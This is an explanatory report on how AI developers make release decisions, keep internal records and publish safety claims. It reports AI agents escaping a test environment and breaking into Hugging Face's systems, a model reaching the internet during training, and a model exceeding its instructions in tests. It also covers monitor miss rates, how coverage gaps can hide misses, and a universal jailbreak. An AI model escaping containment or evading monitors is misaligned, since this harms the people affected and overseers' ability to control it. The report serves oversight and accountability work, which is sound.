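# Internal decision records, monitoring data and incident data missing from public AI safety reports

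## How a release decision is made and what records it leaves

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Before the company lets people use a new model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against its instructions. Someone at the company then makes the release decision, which is whether to make the model available to the public, to selected customers or only to the company's own staff. With a public release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Most of the other records stay inside the company, including the assessments, advice, objections and signatures behind the decision, and the monitoring data and incident records that follow it.

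Developers set out how they make release decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for, what results call for safeguards and who makes the final decision. Anthropic issued the first one in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both name the documents and people involved in a release decision, but they differ on who can stop a release.

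### A model's path through OpenAI

The steps below come from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to sell. It also applies to an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) that only staff will use, if the agent is a substantial step beyond existing capabilities. When training finishes, staff first run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold.

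Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical creates a new kind of route to such harm. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. OpenAI still treats the results of one round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

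OpenAI's framework is less clear about who the testers are, referring only to "our team". In summer 2026, outsiders could not be sure that the team still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

The results go into a Capabilities Report, but the framework does not specify who writes it. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model crossed a threshold, conclude that it did not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. OpenAI wants a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the scores alone do not determine the conclusion.

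Such a judgement can change quickly, as it did for OpenAI's Astra model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It based this on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that after further evaluations it believed Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. These two judgements, made less than four weeks apart, presumably produced two sets of records.

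A model over a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk, and the weaknesses in the information. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the CEO or someone the CEO designates. That person accepts the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model. The SAG cannot block a release, because leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board may reverse a decision. So if a system card mentions that the SAG backed a release,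 it means that advisers chosen by leadership supported it, not that an independent body cleared the model.

The 2025 framework says little about Critical, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI committed to halting further development of any model at that level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra has since reached that level. The September announcement has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, but its link to the framework leads to the page that introduced the 2025 version. The date on which OpenAI adopted a Critical standard and the name of whoever approved it are part of the internal record.

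### The same model at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, the main document is the Risk Report, a written argument about the overall risk from the company's models. Anthropic undertakes to publish one every three to six months, rather than one for each release. A new model, which will usually be released between two reports, gets a system card. If Anthropic judges the new model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks.

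Staff experts carry out the assessment and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The draft and the criticism go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors.

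The Board therefore normally learns of a decision after it has been made. Approval from the Board and the Trust is required only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to a danger that other developers' models pose anyway. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's statement about the Board reversing a decision. Anthropic's Board could presumably still intervene under its ordinary powers over the company's officers, but Anthropic does not explain how. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

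Anthropic's procedure handles disagreement better than OpenAI's, because written criticism accompanies the report to people who could act on it. OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting the reports that reach the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning, but not minority views in the group or the CEO's reasons for going against its advice. Neither company promises to publish objections.

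### The records

These procedures produce decision records, which are internal documents that feed or record a release decision. They include the Capabilities Report, the SAG's recommendation, a colleague's written dissent and the CEO's sign-off. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, adds a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An outsider could learn a lot from those conditions, since they amount to a list of the evidence that should lead the company to reconsider.

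Decision records also cover cases where a company departs from its own rules. Anthropic (2026) still lists such lapses from the policy's first year in its log of changes to the policy. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it answer several times and keeping the best attempt. The company added that it had disclosed these limitations in an "internal Capability Report", which it did not share with readers, and that it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

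Monitoring data are ongoing measurements of how models and users behave, and of what the safeguards catch and miss. Alert counts show how often a monitor flags something. Coverage is the share of activity that is monitored, and time to detection is the delay between an act and the alert. The miss rate, the share of violations that no monitor flags, is the hardest to measure, because missed violations produce no alerts to count. To estimate it, a developer has to plant violations and count how many the monitors miss. In an appendix to its framework, OpenAI suggests having red-teamers, people who play the attacker, pose as a misbehaving agent. If they tried 200 forbidden actions and the monitors caught 190 (invented figures), the miss rate on that test would be 5 per cent.

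Developers do release some numbers of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and pausing the activity if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The target applies to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports an actual measurement. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These times come from a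 single event, and detection time can be measured only for events that somebody detected.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it, so the September escape counts regardless of what the model did once it was outside. If the network controls had stopped the attempt, it would have been a near miss, meaning an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. Incident data consist of the timeline, the computer logs, the transcripts of what the model wrote and did, and the root-cause analysis. A company can keep the same records for a near miss. OpenAI commits to determining the root cause, scope and impact of each incident it investigates, but it writes up the lessons in a retrospective only "if needed".

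Transcripts are of little use to an investigator if a person or an AI agent could have altered them. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 therefore recommend storage that doesn't allow records to be edited once written, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not models in use inside the company or by customers.

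In practice, one kind of record supplies material for another. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitors, which, according to Business Today, would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Incident transcripts therefore produced a monitoring figure, which could support an argument that the next model is safe to release. Links like these form an evidence chain, which runs from a public safety claim back through tests, thresholds and the judgement of named people to raw data.

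### Who gets to see them

A company can publish a record, share it with an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality, give it to a regulator, or keep it internal. It stays internal unless a promise, a contract or a law requires the company to share it.

Anthropic shows its complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of its regular-clearance staff. The public version may be more heavily redacted. An outside reviewer gets a version redacted only where required by law or to protect Anthropic's legal rights, and may publish disagreements but not the confidential material. This review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for a reader to judge its conclusions. In other cases, the company works towards having one.

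An independent review is an examination by an outside body that sees evidence the public does not. People call it an audit when it follows a set standard. OpenAI began its own version in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, outside organisations that study AI systems, as assessors of the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure on-site environment for the work.

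Regulators receive a narrower set of records. In California, large developers send the state confidential summaries of certain risk assessments, and developers must report certain serious incidents. Companies may withhold information for fear that a report will be used against them. This is the argument for a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report in good faith from some legal consequences of what they report.

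Access is limited even inside the company. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, but the summary may omit highly sensitive material. Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. The company documents each report and its findings and updates the Board every quarter. If a breach is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the Board promptly and "may" tell the public.

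### What developers must publish

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each of the three areas, its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and any other context that was decisive. For models beyond High, it also promises information on safeguards. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will publish its findings with each frontier release. These promises are generous on paper, since outsiders most need the reasoning, but OpenAI may redact or summarise "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". It does not promise to mark where it has done so, which means a reader of a summary cannot tell what was left out.

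Anthropic says each Risk Report must describe the threats considered, the evaluation results, the safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic may cut passages to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property or public safety, or to preserve privacy, and it says this list of reasons is not exhaustive. It commits to disclosing that each cut exists and aims to give a brief reason for it.

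These are promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, makes some publication compulsory. By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must have a transparency report on its website. The basic items are:

- the release date, the languages and the types of output that the model supports;
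- its intended uses and the restrictions on use;
- the developer's website and a way to contact the company.

A large developer (yearly revenue above $500 million) must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state how involved outside evaluators were, and describe the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put this in a system card. Under the Act, a developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

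The five-year rule may matter more than it seems to, because the full text will still exist when someone with legal powers asks for it. A developer can satisfy the rest of the duty with summaries, without releasing any recommendations, dissents, sign-offs or monitoring figures.

The definitions of "severe" and "catastrophic" harm can also differ between one company's documents. OpenAI's framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while its *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic also deals with the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A reader needs to know which document's definition applies before relying on a statement that a model poses no unacceptable risk of such harm.

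### Models at work before any system card exists

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, explains that employees can give an internally deployed model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk. Anthropic also worries that a misaligned model in heavy use at an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

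The Hugging Face break-in shows that harm need not wait for a launch: Free Press Journal describes the model responsible as unreleased.

Publication duties mostly start after a developer has begun using a model internally. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so use by staff alone doesn't require a transparency report. OpenAI's main promise to publish applies to major deployments and frontier releases, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months before any system card exists.

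Anthropic goes further by setting a deadline. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those of every model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the model's first day of use, and the policy sets no date by which the company must make the determination. The next Risk Report, which may appear after the model has been in use for some time, must also explain how the company decided to deploy it and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

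## Tracing a published safety claim back to its evidence

The system card Anthropic issued for two of its models on 1 September 2026 is more than 200 pages long, and few readers could check all of it. It is more practical to pick one claim that the release decision depended on and trace its evidence back as far as the public record goes.

### The procedure

Start by copying the claim word for word, with its date, the model it covers and every qualifier. Then look for seven links:

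1. Test result: the number or observation behind the claim.
2. Method: the tasks, the number of attempts, the version of the model and the people who ran the test.
3. Raw data: the scores, transcripts, logs or survey answers that produced the result.
4. Threshold: the level at which the company would have reached the opposite conclusion, and the date on which it set that level.
5. Judgement: the reasoning from the result to the conclusion, including any evidence that pointed the other way.
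6. Sign-off: who accepted the conclusion, and when.
7. Check after release: any later measurement that could have shown the claim to be wrong.

Each link gets one of four marks. "Published" means an outsider can read the item itself, and "summarised" means the developer describes it or gives only its conclusion. "Redacted" means a public document has a visible gap where the item should be. "Absent" means the documents behind the claim don't mention it.

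A safety report with no redactions can still leave out evidence that its claims depend on. The non-profit METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and had no specific redactions to comment on. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that Anthropic's case relied substantially on private evidence that the company had only summarised, including internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey.

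Under "method", it is especially important to identify which version of the model was tested. Developers test a version that almost never refuses requests, and they also test versions with safeguards to see what a user could actually get. A reader needs both results from the same test to know how much difference the safeguards make.

The safeguards may also change between the test and the release. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a general way round the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The claim that AISI tested the safeguards is therefore true only of an earlier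 version than the one customers received.

### A claim about the pace of Anthropic's research

In the opening summary of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic writes that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its development work. This means Anthropic had not found that AI was doubling the speed of that work over a lasting period. The claim matters because faster research leaves less time between model generations to find out what could go wrong.

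Every qualifier narrows the claim. "Sustained" excludes a short burst, though the summary doesn't specify how long a burst may last. "AI-attributable" excludes progress from other causes, such as more computing power. "2×" allows for a large speed-up that falls short of a doubling. "Do not show" describes Anthropic's measurements, which could also fail to show a doubling if they were poor.

Comparing the wording with that of earlier cards also helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, described the model's effect on the pace of research as "in line with current trends". That was hard to test because the trend itself might have been speeding up, whereas the Opus 5.5 wording at least contains a number.

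**Threshold.** Anthropic publishes the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company changed it during the year, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the updated threshold for automating AI research. The card is therefore best compared with the policy in force on the date of the card.

Companies don't always label such changes clearly. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI blogger thezvi identified a change to a different threshold, the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help an attacker, but after the change it covered only models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, a harder standard to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card.

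The Mythos 5.1 card describes Anthropic's "internal measures" as of the start of September. The company compared the model's weaknesses with the abilities of its human researchers, ran a test called CoBench, and tracked several measures of acceleration across the company. It also tracked its models' scores on the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself.

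An analyst calculates a speed-up from the AECI by comparing how fast scores rose before and after a chosen date. If they rose by 10 points a year before it and 19 points a year after (invented figures), development became 1.9 times as fast by this measure. The result depends on which date, benchmarks and models the analyst uses.

The estimated speed-up depended on which models were included. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR published an estimate of 1.9 in November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. As thezvi notes, someone who looks only at the public models can still argue that the pace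 was steady apart from a single jump at the Mythos model, but that argument fails when the internal models are included.

None of these ratios separates AI's contribution from other causes, so a reader can't directly compare 1.5 or 1.9 with the 2 in the claim.

On 17 September, five days before the card, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The index behind this figure measures who leads the work rather than how fast it goes, so the increase can be consistent with the claim that AI had not doubled the pace.

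A rough calculation shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of working time, Claude does its part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 74 per cent of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.35 (1/0.74). For AI-led work alone to double the pace, Claude would have to lead at least half of the work.

The calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead themselves, which may be the larger effect. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. So the index could stay low while the pace of research doubled, or rise quickly while slow human steps held research back. The index does show how fast the situation is changing, so a conclusion that was right in September might not be right by the spring.

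Anthropic also notes that its own models made the ratings. A model may overrate work done by another copy of itself, or misjudge how much the human supervisor contributed. To trust the 26 per cent figure, an outsider would want people to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings, and to know how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

Anthropic adds in its summary that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". The release post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the outside evaluators.

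METR (2026) described its part in more detail. It had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement, and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Anthropic's claim is about the second question, but capability tests mostly help answer the first.

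METR also wrote that it did not intend its work to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The phrase "consistent with" is accurate but weak, because the results of a short capability test could be consistent with a speed-up of either 1.5 or 2.5 times.

**Judgement and sign-off.** Under Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The card's summary gives the conclusion in the company's name, without naming an individual or giving an approval date. An outsider can work out who held the two posts. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, as the Responsible Scaling Officer in November. Knowing who the officers were doesn't show what they read or whether a colleague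 objected.

The reasoning behind the conclusion is also hard to assess from outside when it rests on staff judgement. In July, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that its models already scored near the top, and that the company was "going on vibes". A saturated test cannot distinguish a somewhat better model from a much better one, so staff have to reach the conclusion by their own judgement. METR had similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February Risk Report. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other things, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

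METR checked the Opus 5.5 claim unusually thoroughly after release. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the AECI the estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

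Whether this contradicts the September claim depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Infobae reports that METR put AI's share at about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. A speed-up of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80 per cent of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. At the same 80 per cent share, AI would have doubled the pace only if the total speed-up had reached 2.25, which is above METR's central estimate but well inside its confidence interval.

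So the claim was probably defensible as worded, but by a narrow margin, and readers of the card's summary had little way of knowing how narrow. Some people closer to the evidence think Anthropic has since crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. One of them is Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. She said that, from her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". She may be applying the threshold differently, or giving weight to evidence that the public can't see.

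There is a good deal of that evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the ground that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR did publish a summary of what it had been able to examine, which thezvi reproduces. It included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
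- past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, and figures for training compute;
- headcount, and the progress that Anthropic attributed to particular staff;
- lines of code, spending on AI agents and surveys of staff;
- about 15 interviews.

This serves as a list of the raw data behind the claim. Anyone with the power to demand documents, such as a legislative committee, could start from it.

METR's estimate has weaknesses. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better. In staff surveys, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's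 gain.

The chain for the claim now looks like this:

| Link | What an outsider can see | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | No doubling; a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi | Summarised |
| Method | The kinds of measure, in the Mythos 5.1 card; METR's account of its own test | Summarised |
| Raw data | METR's list of what it examined | Redacted |
| Threshold | The text of the policy, which changed in 2026 | Published |
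| Judgement | The conclusion, with brief reasons | Summarised |
| Sign-off | The two posts responsible, in the policy | Absent |
| Check after release | METR's November findings, without most of the key evidence | Redacted |

The next source to check will be Anthropic's own report on the speed of progress inside the company, including where it stands against its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the 5 November statement in which McCandlish promised the report "in the coming weeks". Readers can then compare its figure for AI's share of the speed-up, the models it includes and the date it measures from with those behind the September claim.

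### A decision not to release: GPT-6.1 Astra

The same procedure works on a decision to hold a model back, though the available evidence runs out sooner. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what its instructions allowed.

The outcome and a one-line summary of a test result are public. "Not reliably" could describe a model that overstepped in one run out of 1,000 or in one out of five. To tell the difference, a reader would need the number of runs, the tasks, the limits the model was under, and the most serious thing it did when it crossed them. The same information for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, would show whether the new model was worse or the company had become stricter.

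The threshold matters just as much here. If OpenAI set a maximum rate of overstepping in advance and the model exceeded it, the decision is evidence that the company's rules can stop a launch. If leadership decided only because the results made them uneasy, the decision may have been just as wise, but it is weaker evidence of what the company will do next time, when competitors may be further ahead.

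OpenAI's main publication promises and California's transparency duty apply only when a model is released, so neither covers a shelved model. Results that persuade a company to stop would show outsiders what failure looks like, but this gap makes them less likely to become public than results that persuade it to go ahead. A company that cancels a public release may also still let staff use the model.

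### How the companies' promises compare

Tracing one claim takes hours, and doing it for every developer would take a team. Scoring studies cover more companies by applying the same criteria to each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed such study of safety frameworks. It scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, it gives a score, the supporting quotations and the reasoning, so readers can trace its claims too.

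Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. These scores are low, but the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and the authors accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Their "peer ceiling" is more informative. It combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, as if one company had earned them all. That company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, using only commitments that at least one developer has already made.

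Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so an outsider has nothing to compare a test result against. On sign-off, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median fell furthest below the peer ceiling in governance, at 20 against 75 per cent, perhaps because companies can copy governance from other industries but have to invent much of the risk analysis.

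The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. The authors argue that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat. For example, Anthropic described the change to the weapons threshold differently in its policy and in its system card.

These scores measure written commitments, which the authors acknowledge may not match practice, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score suggests. The authors also scored whether a commitment was present, rather than its quality. The individual scores are becoming outdated, because Anthropic has since issued several new versions of its policy and OpenAI is rewriting its own. One broader comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. The edition that Stelling and colleagues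 discuss has 33 indicators in six areas of company practice, so it covers more than frameworks but examines them in less depth.

### From missing cards to thin ones

The usual complaint in 2025 was that companies released models without first publishing safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, so outsiders had no safety claims about either model to trace at launch.

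California's SB 53 has since made transparency reports compulsory. Stelling and colleagues note that it also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Developers could still release a model that neither law covers without a card, but for the most capable models, omitting the card now carries a legal risk as well as embarrassment. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 has the same date as the release post.

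However, publishing a safety report on time doesn't let readers trace its claims any further back to the evidence. The Opus 5.5 card came out on time, but the margin behind its claim about the pace of research became clearer only six weeks later.

### What a safety case would add

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. OpenAI proposed using safety cases in September 2026. In August, it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training. A system card can list results without showing which ones the decision depended on. In a safety case, the developer has to write down how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, which is the judgement link in the chain.

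According to Stelling and colleagues, the safety argument for a frontier AI model usually takes one of three forms. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Each form needs different evidence. A test of the model's ability wouldn't support an argument that depends on monitoring, for which the developer would have to show how often the monitors miss something. A developer can't test the finished system while the model is still in training, so its argument would probably have to rely more on safeguards.

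Anthropic's August Risk Report already follows much of this structure. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) sets out eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe misalignment, unknown to Anthropic and present across the model's behaviour, is "very unlikely". In the four claims that support it, such misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These four draw on experience with earlier models, on deliberately flawed training processes, on how Anthropic trained these particular models, and on its alignment tests.

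Four modest reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent. If each one cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three (an invented figure), four independent reasons would cut them by a factor of 81. But if all four depended on the same assumption, and it was wrong, they could fail together. This might happen if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility the company lists among its limitations. With the argument laid out like this, a critic can ask how many of the four reasons would still hold in that case.

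A safety case doesn't supply the missing raw data, and a company can redact it like any other document. It can also be persuasive but wrong, especially when the people who write it want to release the model. Someone outside the team who has access to the evidence has to try to find flaws in the argument.

Even so, this form of argument would have helped with the Opus 5.5 claim. To use it to argue that AI had not caused a sustained doubling, Anthropic would have had to defend at least four statements: that the AECI tracks the real pace of development, that the total speed-up was below a stated figure, that AI caused no more than a stated share of it, and that the calculation included every model its researchers were using. To defend the last, Anthropic would have had to say in September how it was treating its unreleased models.

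## Reading the monitoring figures that developers publish

Staff inside a company can see many numbers that show how well its monitors work, but outsiders see few of them.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company deals with possible violence on ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account, and a person then reads the flagged activity in context, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant. The reviewer may dismiss the case or send it for closer review. If the user has broken a serious rule, OpenAI bans the account, and it refers some cases to the police. Users can appeal a ban.

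Each of these steps produces a count that staff can follow on a monitoring dashboard. The dashboard might show how many accounts the software flagged this week, how many of those flags reviewers dismissed, how many bans followed and how many appeals succeeded. For AI agents, it would count runs (each run is one attempt at a task) and also show what share of them the monitors covered.

Developers publish periodic misuse reports, which consist mostly of case studies, and totals such as the number of banned accounts. Occasionally they also publish a one-off statistic. Most of these figures show how many cases led to action, but not how many alerts staff reviewed or how many cases the monitors missed.

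### What a figure needs

A reader needs six things to interpret a monitoring figure:

1. Denominator: the total that the count comes from, such as all users in a week or all agent runs in a month.
2. Coverage: the share of that total that the monitors examined.
3. Miss rate: the share of violations that raised no alert, and whether that includes violations in activity that nobody monitored.
4. False-alarm rate: the share of harmless activity that the monitors flagged anyway.
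5. Time to detection: the delay before an alert, along with an estimate of how many cases nobody detected.
6. Trend: earlier values of the same figure, under the same definition and with the same monitor.

The fifth item needs both parts. Suppose agents escape from a test environment ten times, and the monitors flag eight of the escapes within 15 minutes but miss the other two. The developer could truthfully report that every alert came within 15 minutes without mentioning the two missed escapes.

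### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer's agents carry out 1,000,000 runs in a month, 100 of which are harmful. A monitor examines every run. It catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

If a monitor raises 80 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, only 7.4 per cent of its alerts are real. Reviewers have to read 13 or 14 alerts for each harmful run they find, even though the monitor is wrong about only one harmless run in 1,000, because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. A monitor can therefore have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent while more than 90 per cent of its alerts are false, so a reader has to check which of the two percentages a company is quoting.

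Now suppose the developer monitors only a random half of the runs. The monitor catches 40 of the 50 harmful runs in that half, and all 50 in the unmonitored half go unnoticed. The table compares this case with the original one and with a month in which the monitor covers every run but twice as many runs are harmful.

| | Full coverage | Half coverage | Full coverage, harm doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
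| Harmful runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Real alerts | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 500 | about 1,000 |
| All alerts | about 1,080 | about 540 | about 1,160 |
| Harmful runs missed | 20 | 60 | 40 |

When the monitor examines only half of the runs, alerts fall by half while missed cases triple. A developer that published only the number of alerts could present the fall as progress. Publishing the number of confirmed cases instead wouldn't help, since it also falls by half. Even the miss rate could mislead, because it stays at 20 per cent for the runs that the monitor examined but rises from 20 to 60 per cent for all runs.

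Most alerts are false alarms, so the total number of alerts is a poor measure of harm. When harm doubles, the total rises by only about 7 per cent, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

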